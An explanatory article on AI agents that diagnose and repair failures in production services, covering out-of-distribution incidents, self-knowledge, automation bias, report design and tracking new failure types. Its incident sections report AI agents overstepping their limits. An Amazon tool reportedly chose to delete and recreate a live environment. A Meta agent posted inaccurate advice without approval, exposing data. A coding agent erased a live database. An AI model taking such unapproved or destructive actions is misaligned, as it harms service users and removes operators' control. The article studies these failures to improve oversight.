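# Out-of-distribution detection and self-knowledge in AI systems that run production services

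## How AI systems diagnose failures in running services

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input is unlike the cases used to train or tune a system. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell what it knows or can do from what it doesn't or can't. Both now matter to companies that run email, payments, online shops and other software services, because AI systems investigate failures in those services, name a probable cause and sometimes carry out the repair. These systems do well on failures that resemble past ones, but a new failure with familiar symptoms can lead them to a confident wrong answer, and a repair based on it can make the outage worse.

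An incident is an event that disrupts or degrades a running service and needs a response. Root cause analysis is finding the fault that started an incident, as distinct from its symptoms.

### One incident, from alert to repair

In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied a year of incidents, 653 in all, in Microsoft's email service, which delivers about 150 billion messages a day. They divide an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. One of the simplest incidents was a full disk, which made many processes crash with input/output errors. The paper gives only the symptom and cause of this incident, but a typical response would go like this.

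A monitor, a program that tracks some measurement of the service, counts crashing processes and raises an alert when the count passes a limit. The alert shows only this symptom, and nothing in it suggests that a disk is the cause.

In triage, a person or a program judges how serious a problem is and picks a team to handle it. The alert then goes to that team's on-call engineer, the member whose turn it is to respond at any hour. Mistakes are easy to make in triage. If faulty machines cause many processes to crash at once, the problem looks like a faulty software release, so the alert might well go to the software's developers before the people who maintain the machines.

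The engineer diagnoses the failure using telemetry, the records that a running system keeps about itself. *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes its three main forms as logs, metrics and traces. Logs are text records of individual events. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as memory in use or requests per second. A trace follows one user's request through the parts of a service. In this case the logs would show failed writes, which a dying drive or a change of permissions could also cause, and the metric for free disk space would show whether the disk was full.

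The engineer may also open a runbook, a set of written instructions for diagnosing or repairing a known kind of failure. Microsoft calls these troubleshooting guides. Chen and colleagues report that the guides fall out of date as the service changes, that some steps are too vague to follow, and that some guides leave out common checks, such as disk space.

Mitigation means freeing space, restarting the crashed processes and watching until the service behaves normally. A restart alone would help for a few minutes at most, since the processes would hit the same full disk. The disk may have filled because a clean-up job had stopped deleting old log files. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain of causes that an operator could have acted on. By that definition, the broken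 clean-up job would be the root cause and the full disk a consequence. Their survey also uses a longer life cycle of six stages. It separates localisation (which component is at fault) from diagnosis (how the failure came about), and it adds a last stage, learning, in which the team turns a verified outcome into a new runbook, test or monitor.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

The earliest AI systems for diagnosing failures were classifiers. Engineers label past incidents with failure types, such as "full disk" or "expired certificate", and train a model to map telemetry to one of the labels. Other early methods rank the components most likely to contain the fault, a task that Zhang and colleagues distinguish from naming the type of failure. A plain classifier can't return "none of these" unless its builders add that option. If "full disk" isn't one of its labels, it will still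 give a full-disk incident whichever label fits best.

Classifiers also need many examples of each type, and real incident records rarely contain them. When Chen and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard classifier, on the email service's incidents, it scored 0.022 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They attributed the low score mainly to a few categories recurring often while many others hardly recur.

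Language models offered a way around the shortage because they can work from a few past cases included in the prompt. An early attempt at Microsoft, by Ahmed and colleagues, used only an incident's title and summary. Chen and colleagues' system, RCACopilot, uses more evidence. An alert triggers a "handler", a workflow that engineers built to gather logs, error traces and measurements for that type of alert. A language model condenses the result to about 120 words. The system then searches the archive for the five most similar past incidents, each from a different category. The model picks either the one that shares a root cause with the new incident or "Unseen incident", and writes an explanation.

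The search scores each past incident with a simple formula:

similarity = 1 / (1 + *d*) × e^(−0.3 *t*)

Here *d* is the distance between the two incidents' descriptions once software has turned them into lists of numbers, and *t* is the time between the incidents. If *t* is in days, the time term leaves an incident from a week ago with about 12% of its weight and one from 20 days ago with about 0.25%. Chen and colleagues chose this term because most repeats in their records came within 20 days. The drawback is that a failure last seen in the spring hardly counts as a precedent in the autumn.

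RCACopilot scored 0.766 on a measure where XGBoost scored 0.022. Its score fell to 0.533 when rare categories counted as much as common ones. These results are for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and are now dated, but any system that reasons from an archive has less evidence to use where the archive contains few examples.

In the full-disk incident, RCACopilot had no earlier example to draw on and created a new category, "I/O Bottleneck", citing the input/output errors and the crashes on several machines. Engineers later filed the incident under "DiskFull". Chen and colleagues regard the two labels as closely aligned, which seems generous. A bottleneck suggests too much data moving through the system, so an engineer would naturally try to reduce or spread the load, when the actual fix is to free up or add disk space.

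The most recent kind of diagnostic system is the operations agent, an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that investigates incidents and may propose or carry out repairs. RCACopilot collects only what its handler specifies, so it misses any check that nobody thought to include. An agent chooses each query based on the last result. If writes were failing, for example, it could check the free space on each affected machine even if no runbook mentioned it. As Zhao and colleagues describe the process, an agent keeps a set of candidate causes, requests evidence that would distinguish between them, and updates the set. It then queries again, acts, stops, or escalates the decision to a human engineer. Zhao and colleagues cite production comparisons in which much of the agents' advantage came from gathering better evidence rather than from reasoning better over the same evidence.

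The same tools can give an agent the power to change the service by restarting a process, deleting files, undoing a release or redirecting traffic. Zhao and colleagues treat that power as separate from skill. An agent may be excellent at investigating failures and still have no permission to change anything, and it doesn't gain permissions when more evidence helps it narrow the list of possible causes.

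### Who uses operations agents, and with what authority

Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports a survey of 2,050 people in ten countries, in which 62% of IT and engineering professionals frequently relied on AI agents to work out why their systems broke. Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), the announcement of the same survey, reports that 20% use agents for this "all the time". It also dates the interviews to February and March 2026, so the figures may well understate use at the end of the year. Splunk, which Cisco owns, sells monitoring tools, so it has an interest in the finding that 56% of respondents could not measure such things as the quality of a language model's answers. Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) reports that 86% saw faster detection thanks to agents, while 14% said recovery had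 become slower. Engineers use the term "verification tax" for the time they spend checking an agent's reasoning before they trust it.

Most organisations keep a person between the diagnosis and the repair. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) summarises a survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace, in which 70% of respondents used agents in IT operations and system monitoring, and people verified more than two thirds of agents' decisions. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners want help with root cause analysis but worry about AI that acts without oversight.

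Organisations may even have become less willing to allow unsupervised changes. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents at such organisations let automated checks alone approve certain changes to live systems, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. A 19-point fall in one month is suspiciously large, and a different mix of respondents could explain part of it. The question also covered all kinds of changes, including new code, and not only repairs during an incident.

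Researchers have been more cautious than vendors. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models, grading each by what it did in its evaluation, not by what its designers hoped for. Fourteen gave advice to a human who made every decision. Six chose their own queries but could not change anything. Two could alter a service without a new human decision, both within tight limits. Nissist carries out the steps of a troubleshooting guide that its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers. The evidence for it is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can undo its own changes, but its developers tested it on benchmarks, not in production.

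Vendors have gone further since the audit's literature search closed in August 2026. *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (MarketBeat, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division has made an Ops Agent generally available to help investigate and resolve problems. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a product from the start-up NeuBird that makes an agent the incident commander, the role that directs the response. Customers set the approvals the agent needs. Both accounts rely on the sellers' statements at a trade event, so they are evidence that the products exist, but they don't establish how well the products diagnose failures.

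### Abnormal is not the same as new

An incident is familiar to a system if it resembles the cases the system was built or tuned on, and out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, if it does not. The same incident can therefore be familiar to one system and unfamiliar to another. Full disks are an old problem that almost any engineer has seen, but this one was unfamiliar to RCACopilot because its archive held no example. For a classifier, the reference cases are the labelled incidents in its training data, but for an agent they are harder to define. A modern language model's general training text certainly included full disks, but it may have included nothing about how a full disk affects one company's email service.

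An unfamiliar incident is easy to confuse with an anomaly, which is any departure from normal behaviour, such as crashes above the usual rate or messages piling up in a queue. Detecting an anomaly requires knowing only how the healthy service behaves, while recognising a new kind of failure requires a record of past failures and their causes. In the email service's records, machines ran out of network ports 27 times in the year. Every occurrence was an anomaly, but only the first could have been a new kind of failure.

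The opposite case, in which an unfamiliar failure has symptoms that closely resemble those of a familiar one, is more dangerous. This is a look-alike failure, and researchers who study OOD detection call the general problem near-OOD. Twice in the same year, processes crashed across a whole group of servers because an attacker was exploiting a remote administration tool. Chen and colleagues note that the engineers had never met this type of attack and had no guide for it. A monitor that counts crashes would catch the attack and the full disk equally well. But a diagnostic system with full disks and no such attacks in its records could detect the anomaly within seconds, match the crashes to the most similar failure in its records, and recommend clearing disk space while the attack continued. The input/output errors could distinguish the two incidents, but only if the system checks for them.

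### Two questions about every diagnosis

Anyone who builds or evaluates such a system should consider both OOD detection and self-knowledge. OOD detection is the ability to recognize when an incident is unlike those the system has seen before. Self-knowledge is the system's ability to judge whether its own answer is right. A system is often right about familiar incidents and wrong about unfamiliar ones, but two cases from the email service show how this pattern can fail.

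On 33 occasions, messages there were stuck for a long time in the queue for outgoing mail. An invalid setting entered by a customer caused 11 of these incidents, and a network problem that cut off the identity-checking service caused the other 22. A system with all 33 in its archive would be correct to treat the next stuck queue as familiar, but if it knew only the queue's length, it could do little better than guess the more common cause. Chen and colleagues measured how much the evidence matters. RCACopilot scored 0.379 with only the alert's type and scope, half its score with a summary of the full diagnostic data, although the test incidents were the same and so equally familiar in both runs.

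The full disk can show the reverse, that an agent can have good grounds for confidence in its diagnosis of an unfamiliar failure. Suppose an agent has no record of such a failure and checks the free space on every machine where processes are crashing. It finds one disk with no space left and proposes clearing some old files. An engineer approves, and the crashes stop. The agent's diagnosis was supported first by a direct measurement and then by the result of the repair.

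## How a confident wrong diagnosis does damage

When an agent mistakes an attack for a full disk, an engineer may follow its advice and delete old log files, which could erase the record of how the attacker got in. An agent with permission to delete files may do the same without asking anyone. Even if the engineer changes nothing, they may lose half an hour checking disks. Companies have had to publicly explain some cases of wrong advice and wrong repairs. False leads that only waste time rarely make the news, so most evidence on them comes from experiments.

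### Wrong advice from an outdated page

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in one week in early March 2026. Amazon attributes one of them to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says its own systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, and that it has since updated its internal guidance.

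Amazon gave this account to correct the press. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that its cloud division, AWS, had no part in them. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. Amazon does not address the deleted reference in its correction.

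The two sides may be describing the same approval policy. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* cites Business Insider's account of internal documents, in which a senior vice president announced 90 days of stricter rules for about 335 critical systems. Under these rules, two people had to review an engineer's work before any code change. The requirement applied to everyone who changed a critical system, whether or not they used AI, so Amazon's denial can be accurate even though its engineers faced more checks.

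The same documents link Amazon's AI tool Q to an outage on March 2, when shoppers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. This is probably the wiki case, since Amazon acknowledges only one outage involving AI, but its statement gives no date. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in another outage on March 5. The documents attribute that outage to a change that bypassed the formal approval process, so AI apparently played no part in the larger loss.

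Amazon also maintains that the cause of the AI-related outage was "unrelated to AI". Whether that is true depends on what counts as a cause. Amazon means the missing limits on how far one mistake could spread. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, the root cause in the chain of events Amazon published would be the outdated page, which someone could have corrected or removed before any tool read it.

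The tool had an outdated fact in place of the current one. That is arguably worse than having no fact, because an answer with a source looks better supported than a guess. According to a post from CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, senior reliability engineers at a meeting in Bengaluru also thought stale runbooks might be worse than none, because people act on them confidently and wrongly. These are opinions from a single event, but Amazon's case is consistent with them. The case also shows a limit of OOD detection. The engineer's question may have matched the wiki page very well. If the change was in the service, a detector that compared the question with the archive would have found nothing unusual.

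Amazon's statement omits what the engineer was trying to do, so the engineer may have been making a routine change rather than diagnosing a failure. It also omits whether the tool showed the page's age and whether the engineer checked the advice. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether a better-designed answer would have prevented the outage.

A similar incident at Meta is a little better documented, because The Information reported it from internal communications and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that the answer was inaccurate and that an employee acted on it. For almost two hours, employees had access to company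 and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

The spokesperson said that nobody mishandled user data, that a footer identified the author as a bot, and that the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident with other checks. That may well be true, but a standard footer appears under good and bad answers alike, so it gives the reader no particular reason to check this one. Neither outlet describes the advice, so it is unclear what knowledge the agent lacked.

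### A wrong repair with real permissions

Kiro is an Amazon coding tool that can write code and change running systems. In December 2025, AWS engineers were using it on Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, when the service went down in one region. The Financial Times reported the incident, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report and Amazon's replies. Amazon also published a rebuttal.

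| Point | Financial Times's sources | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Neither confirms nor denies it |
| What made it possible | Kiro had its operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve the change | The engineer had broader permissions than expected; Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Extent | 13 hours | "Extremely limited": one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries about it |
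| Another outage involving AI | An earlier one involved Q Developer, a coding assistant | It is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out the silence in the first row. The last row may be partly a dispute about wording. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* attributes the claim about Q Developer to three employees and reports Amazon's position that this incident affected no customer-facing service, which is a narrower claim than denying that anything happened.

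Amazon calls the December outage user error and argues that misconfigured access could cause the same problem with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand. This explanation is compatible with the Financial Times's, because excess permissions explain how Kiro could delete an environment but not why it chose to. A script with the same permissions would delete only what its author had written it to delete, but an agent selects its own actions, so broad permissions expose the service to any bad choice it might make. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which gives a second person a chance to catch such a choice.

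No public source establishes what information Kiro had. An environment here means the servers, settings and data that a program needs to run. Rebuilding one from scratch is a reasonable way to fix a broken test environment, because nobody is waiting to use it. Kiro may have lacked the information that this environment was live, or may have had it and given it too little weight. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* mentions that the engineers had asked for a fix to a minor bug. The other accounts lack this detail, so it deserves some caution, but if it is right, the repair was far out of proportion to the fault. Kiro may even have diagnosed the bug correctly and only chosen the wrong repair.

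The missing fact is easier to identify in a smaller case from outside incident response. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation with wrong information about which resources were real and which were safe to delete. A clean-up meant to remove duplicates erased the live site, including a database with years of course data.

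Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support and later wrote that letting the agent make and execute changes end to end had removed the checks that should have stopped it. The useful check would have been to compare the list of things to delete with what the live site was using. Reviewing the agent's reasoning might not have been enough, because deleting duplicates is sensible if they really are duplicates. A deletion can also be impossible to undo, which matters when a team weighs the harm from a wrong repair against the harm from waiting for a person.

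### False leads and why people follow them

A false lead does harm even if nobody changes the service, because the real fault continues while engineers investigate the wrong one. Two human biases, anchoring and automation bias, can prolong the delay. Anchoring pulls later estimates toward the first one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

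*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software for security flaws, summarises earlier research on automation bias in people. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the automation did not flag. An engineer given a wrong full-disk diagnosis could make both errors by clearing the disk and never opening the sign-in records.

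*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

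This experiment is especially relevant to operations because it opened with a run of correct suggestions. An agent that handles familiar incidents well will earn trust in the same way, and engineers will still trust it at the first new failure that looks like a familiar one. The exact percentages don't carry over, though, because the AI product was simulated and engineers might well stop using a real tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

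Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline.

A pathology experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. Each judgement was classified by whether it put the figure above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong AI output led experts to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, correct output led them to fix a mistake. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate of harmful reversals when it was wrong was higher than 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting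 errors larger, which is a concern for anyone who has to diagnose an outage quickly.

The pathologists may have resisted better because they had already committed to an answer. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But the mammogram and pathology experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

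Training may help people reject an AI's wrong advice without making them more willing to accept its correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, on identifying aircraft with the help of AI suggestions. The public followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at 3.9%, but the cadets seemed no less reluctant to accept correct advice. A team that teaches its engineers to distrust an agent could therefore lead them to reject correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones.

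Engineers may do better than most of these participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. On-call engineers are also experts, and they have a stake in the answer. *ARGUS* (2026), which assessed a diagnostic tool with six engineers from one on-call team, notes that these engineers verify each command before they run it.

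That habit is valuable, but it protects more against a bad command than a bad diagnosis. A command to clear a disk can be correct even when the disk isn't the problem. Experts also differ in how much they can check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently. The diagnosis of an unfamiliar failure is likely to be hard to verify, so an engineer's experience may help least in the incidents where an agent is most likely to be wrong.

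### What engineers wanted from a diagnosis

The most relevant evidence on how engineers read an AI's diagnosis comes from Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) built two versions of an AI system that investigates failures in the company's nightly product tests, one with a single agent and one that divides the work among several. Investigating these test failures is similar to investigating an outage, since someone has to search the logs of several devices and decide whether the product, the test software or the surroundings caused the failure.

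Each report gave a likely root cause and a confidence value, followed by log evidence, reasoning, next steps, assumptions and limitations. Six practitioners rated reports on two real failures and then discussed them for about 80 minutes. They saw no systematic difference between the two versions. They valued the evidence most, because it led them to relevant log entries and gave them a starting point even when they rejected the proposed cause. An agent that is wrong about the cause can therefore still save an engineer some searching, if its report keeps the evidence separate from the conclusions.

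The practitioners also warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion in a report could keep influencing an investigation after the engineer had put the report aside. If the agent calls something normal, one said, "you might not even think about looking there." This error of omission is hard to notice afterwards because the engineer takes no wrong action that anyone could trace. Some of the evidence also had wrong timestamps, which made the log entries difficult to find.

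The practitioners understandably found the confidence value hard to interpret. Nobody had compared it with how often the agent was right, so a high value had no established meaning. Models' confidence values also tend to be too high. The practitioners still wanted a low or medium value shown near the top of the report, presumably as a warning to read the rest more carefully.

The practitioners found the reports of little use for simple or familiar failures, which experienced staff could diagnose without help. They expected the reports to be more useful for unfamiliar failures and for less experienced colleagues, but a wrong diagnosis is also more likely and harder to spot in those conditions.

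The study was small. It did not independently establish the correct diagnoses or time engineers working without the agent, so it can't show whether the reports saved more time than their false leads wasted. Still, its account of what practitioners found useful or confusing is more specific about this kind of work than the medical experiments can be.

### How to present a diagnosis

If a report gives only a cause and a confidence value, the engineer can only accept the diagnosis or start the investigation again. A better report shows the evidence for and against the cause, and what the agent did not check. Suppose processes have crashed on 12 servers and an agent suspects full disks. Its report might contain the following.

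| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Probable cause | Full disks on servers 3, 7 and 9 |
| Evidence for | No free space on those three servers; failed writes in their logs between 02:10 and 02:25 |
| Evidence against | The other nine servers crashed with plenty of free space |
| Not checked | Sign-in records for the remote administration tool |
| Next step | Read those records for an unexpected sign-in before the first crash |

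The evidence for a diagnosis should link directly to the original records, as the Westermo practitioners asked. They preferred a window of time to a single precise timestamp. If the agent relied on a runbook or wiki page, the report should also give the date someone last confirmed the page was correct. Amazon's engineer might have hesitated over a page that nobody had checked for two years.

Links to the underlying measurements matter more than a well-written explanation. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A fluent paragraph about why a full disk causes crashes is no easier to check than the diagnosis itself, while a link to the free-space measurement takes seconds to check.

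Evidence against the diagnosis gives the engineer a reason to doubt it when doubt is useful. In the example, nine of the crashed servers had free disk space, which should stop anyone from treating disk space as the whole explanation. An experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025) offers some support for giving people more than a bare answer. When a language model's guess was wrong, participants who saw arguments were more accurate than those who did not. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it justifies testing this layout on engineers but doesn't prove that it works.

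The list of unchecked items is meant to prevent errors of omission, but it conflicts with one of the Westermo findings. The practitioners were content to have the assumptions and limitations hidden at first, and mentions of the agent's internal retrieval limits confused them. Still, an engineer needs to know if a retrieval limit kept the agent from seeing part of the logs. The agent should probably describe the resulting gap, writing "did not read server 7's logs after 02:25" instead of "retrieval limit reached", so that the engineer knows which logs to check. One or two specific gaps belong beside the diagnosis, and general warnings about AI can go in the hidden section.

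The order of the report matters too. The Westermo practitioners thought the root cause could usefully come first in a meeting, but they preferred to start with the evidence when investigating failures in the test software. Starting with the evidence also gives engineers a chance to form their own view before the agent's conclusion can anchor them. A stricter design would hide the conclusion until the engineer had entered a guess. This would be tedious for recurring faults such as full disks and would take up time during an outage, so a team might reserve it for unfamiliar-looking incidents or irreversible repairs.

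## Recording known failures and measuring how often new ones arrive

A team that wants an agent to take more care with unfamiliar incidents has to decide what to compare each incident with. It could use the organisation's incident record, the model's training data, or the service as it is today. The same incident can be familiar by one of these comparisons and unfamiliar by another.

### Three references for familiarity

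The incident record holds past incidents, their causes and the runbooks written for them. It is the easiest reference to use because the team can search it, count its entries and correct them. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) compares current operations agents to newly hired engineers, because they start each incident without the organisation's history. An experienced engineer who recognises a fault can go straight to the likely cause, but an agent needs access to the record to do so.

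Operators usually can't inspect a model's training data, so they have to guess what it covers. Besides common faults such as full disks, the data may cover some real outages, because large cloud companies publish reviews of them. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark built from such reviews by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. A company's private incident record is much less likely to be in the training data.

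Without that private record, GPT-4 scored 0.026 on the email service's incidents, against 0.766 for RCACopilot, which supplied past cases. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because without examples GPT-4 also could not know the engineers' category names, such as "HubPortExhaustion". In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) tested this more fairly by asking models to describe the cause in their own words. Adding random past incidents to the prompt improved scores by 5.9%, while adding the most relevant ones improved them by 49.7%. Random incidents also show the model what an answer should look like, so most of the gain from the relevant ones came from their content.

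The current state of the service is the hardest reference to keep up to date. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents at Meta. In one group of incidents with the same symptoms (rejected requests and crashing processes), the same checks were useful each time, but the affected service, the recent changes and the source of the traffic differed. The agent therefore uses past incidents only to suggest causes and tests, and must support any finding with evidence from the current incident.

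The table shows how the three references can disagree. The first row is the email service's full disk, and the other two are invented.

| Incident | In the record? | In the training data? | Does old knowledge still fit the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full disk | No | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Network ports run out for the 28th time | Yes | The general problem, but probably not this service's version | Yes, if the servers haven't changed |
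| Write errors after a move to network storage | Yes | Yes | No, the runbook checks the wrong disk |

A detector that used only the record would flag the first incident and miss the third. The false alarm would waste a few minutes of an engineer's time. The miss is more serious, because the agent would follow an outdated runbook with no warning that anything had changed.

### How often new failures arrive

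Chen and colleagues studied a year of incidents at an email service and found that 163 of 653 (24.96%) had a new root cause category. Of the incidents that recurred, 93.80% did so within 20 days. If the other 490 incidents were all recurrences, about 460 came within 20 days of an earlier incident in the same category. A team can therefore gain a lot by recording each diagnosis the day it is made instead of waiting for a runbook.

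Matching failures to past ones cannot identify the cause of the remaining quarter, and some of those failures were serious. Of the ten example categories Chen and colleagues describe, two had the higher severity rating: a certificate problem that occurred three times and the attack that occurred twice.

Counting each recurrence separately also overstates how much a system needs to know. The network problem that blocked outgoing mail occurred 22 times in one week, so a system could get the last 21 right by copying the first diagnosis.

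How often incidents recur depends partly on how quickly a team fixes their causes. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues note that a permanent fix can take weeks or months to reach every customer, and the fault can return in the meantime. A team that fixed causes faster would see fewer repeats, so a larger share of its incidents would be new even though its service had become more reliable.

For these reasons, one email service cannot represent all services, and figures from elsewhere vary. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues compared incidents from more than 1,000 services at a company they call CompanyX. Of these incidents, 18.8% had a highly relevant precedent, 10.7% had nothing similar in the record, and the other 70.5% fell somewhere between. These figures measure similarity of wording, though, and two incidents with similar descriptions can have different causes.

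Saha and Hoi studied about 2,000 incident investigations at Salesforce in *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022). They counted an incident as a repeat if its symptom, cause and resolution resembled those of an earlier one. Repeats persisted throughout the period and took about as long to resolve as other incidents. Saha and Hoi attribute this to the lack of a good way to reuse past investigations.

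*Incident Memory* (2026) reports that procedures mined from past investigations covered 84.3% of incidents in a public data set. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports less encouraging results from 22 incidents in a single system that runs language-model agents. Failures that never reached a human in usable form kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, each time in a new form, even as the developers added defences. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), cites an audit of past failures in which the resulting checks blocked 87% of repeats but prevented no new class of failure. The system is small, but this is the pattern to expect from checks based on past failures.

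Averaging these figures would be meaningless because some count causes, some count wording and some count procedures. A team needs its own figure, which it can get by going through its record in date order, marking each incident whose cause has not appeared before, and counting the marks by month. It should ignore the first few months, when almost everything is new because the record is nearly empty. Doing the count twice, once with every incident included and once with each burst of repeats treated as a single incident, would show how much the bursts affect the result.

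### How broad a category should be

The share of new incidents depends heavily on how the team defines a category. If a record starts empty, each category produces exactly one new incident, its first. The share of new incidents is then

new share = *K* / *N*

where *K* is the number of categories that occur and *N* is the number of incidents. A team can therefore change the answer just by merging or splitting categories.

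Two other studies show how large the effect can be. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorted 156 severe incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models into four categories. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 incidents from several AI products into five categories and 23 narrower failure modes. The table applies the formula to both studies, treating each record as if it had started empty.

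| Incidents | Categories | Share that would count as new |
|---|---|---|
| 156 in Microsoft's AI service | 4 | 2.6% |
| 150 in various AI products | 5 | 3.3% |
| The same 150 | 23 | 15.3% |

With only four categories, almost no failures count as new. About 60% of the incidents in Microsoft's AI service were "inference engine failures", a label that covers timeouts, crashes and memory leaks, so a new kind of memory leak would count as a known failure. The engineers applied the labels very consistently, but consistent labels can still be too broad for measuring how often new failures arrive.

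Categories can also be too narrow. If a label includes the server's name and the exact error message, nearly every incident counts as new because it matches nothing in the record.

A reasonable rule is to put two incidents in the same category if the same check would confirm the cause and the same repair would fix it. This rule still leaves some choices, because a repair can be temporary or lasting. A broken clean-up job and a surge of mail can both fill a disk, and freeing space helps with both, but the lasting repairs differ. The team could record "full disk" as a broad label and the reason it filled as a narrow one, then report the rate of new failures at both levels.

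Diviner records each reviewed incident as a short entry that separates its scope, symptoms, relevant change, cause, distinguishing evidence and mitigation. It indexes symptoms separately from causes, so a search for crashing processes can return past incidents that looked alike but had different causes.

### When the service changes

A record can become less accurate even if nobody edits it, because the service it describes changes. This is called drift, and it takes three forms.

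- **Drift in inputs:** The telemetry changes but the failures do not. A new software version might word its disk errors differently, so a familiar failure looks new.
- **Drift in causes:** Some failures become more or less common, or new ones appear.
- **Drift in the link between them:** The same symptom comes to indicate a different cause. After a move to network storage, write errors that used to mean a full disk might mean a broken connection.

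Drift in the link is the most dangerous kind for an agent because the incident still looks familiar, but the old diagnosis is now wrong. Researchers often call this concept drift, though some use that term for all three kinds.

The causes of failure can change a lot over time. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined hard drives at the storage company Backblaze. The monthly failure rate fell from 0.19% at the start of 2015 to 0.02% at the end, so a model tuned in January would have predicted far too many failures in December. The study also found that retraining models periodically helped.

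Retraining can't help much if the record still contains outdated diagnoses. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the age of past incidents and so can't give current causes priority over obsolete ones. RCACopilot favours recent incidents, but age is a poor guide to whether a diagnosis still applies. Yesterday's release may have invalidated a diagnosis from last week but left a three-year-old one about full disks correct.

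Runbooks become outdated for the same reason. In the email service, engineers added a table of errors to a dashboard, but the runbook did not mention it at first, so anyone who followed the runbook would have missed a useful shortcut. Amazon's outdated wiki page contributed to an outage.

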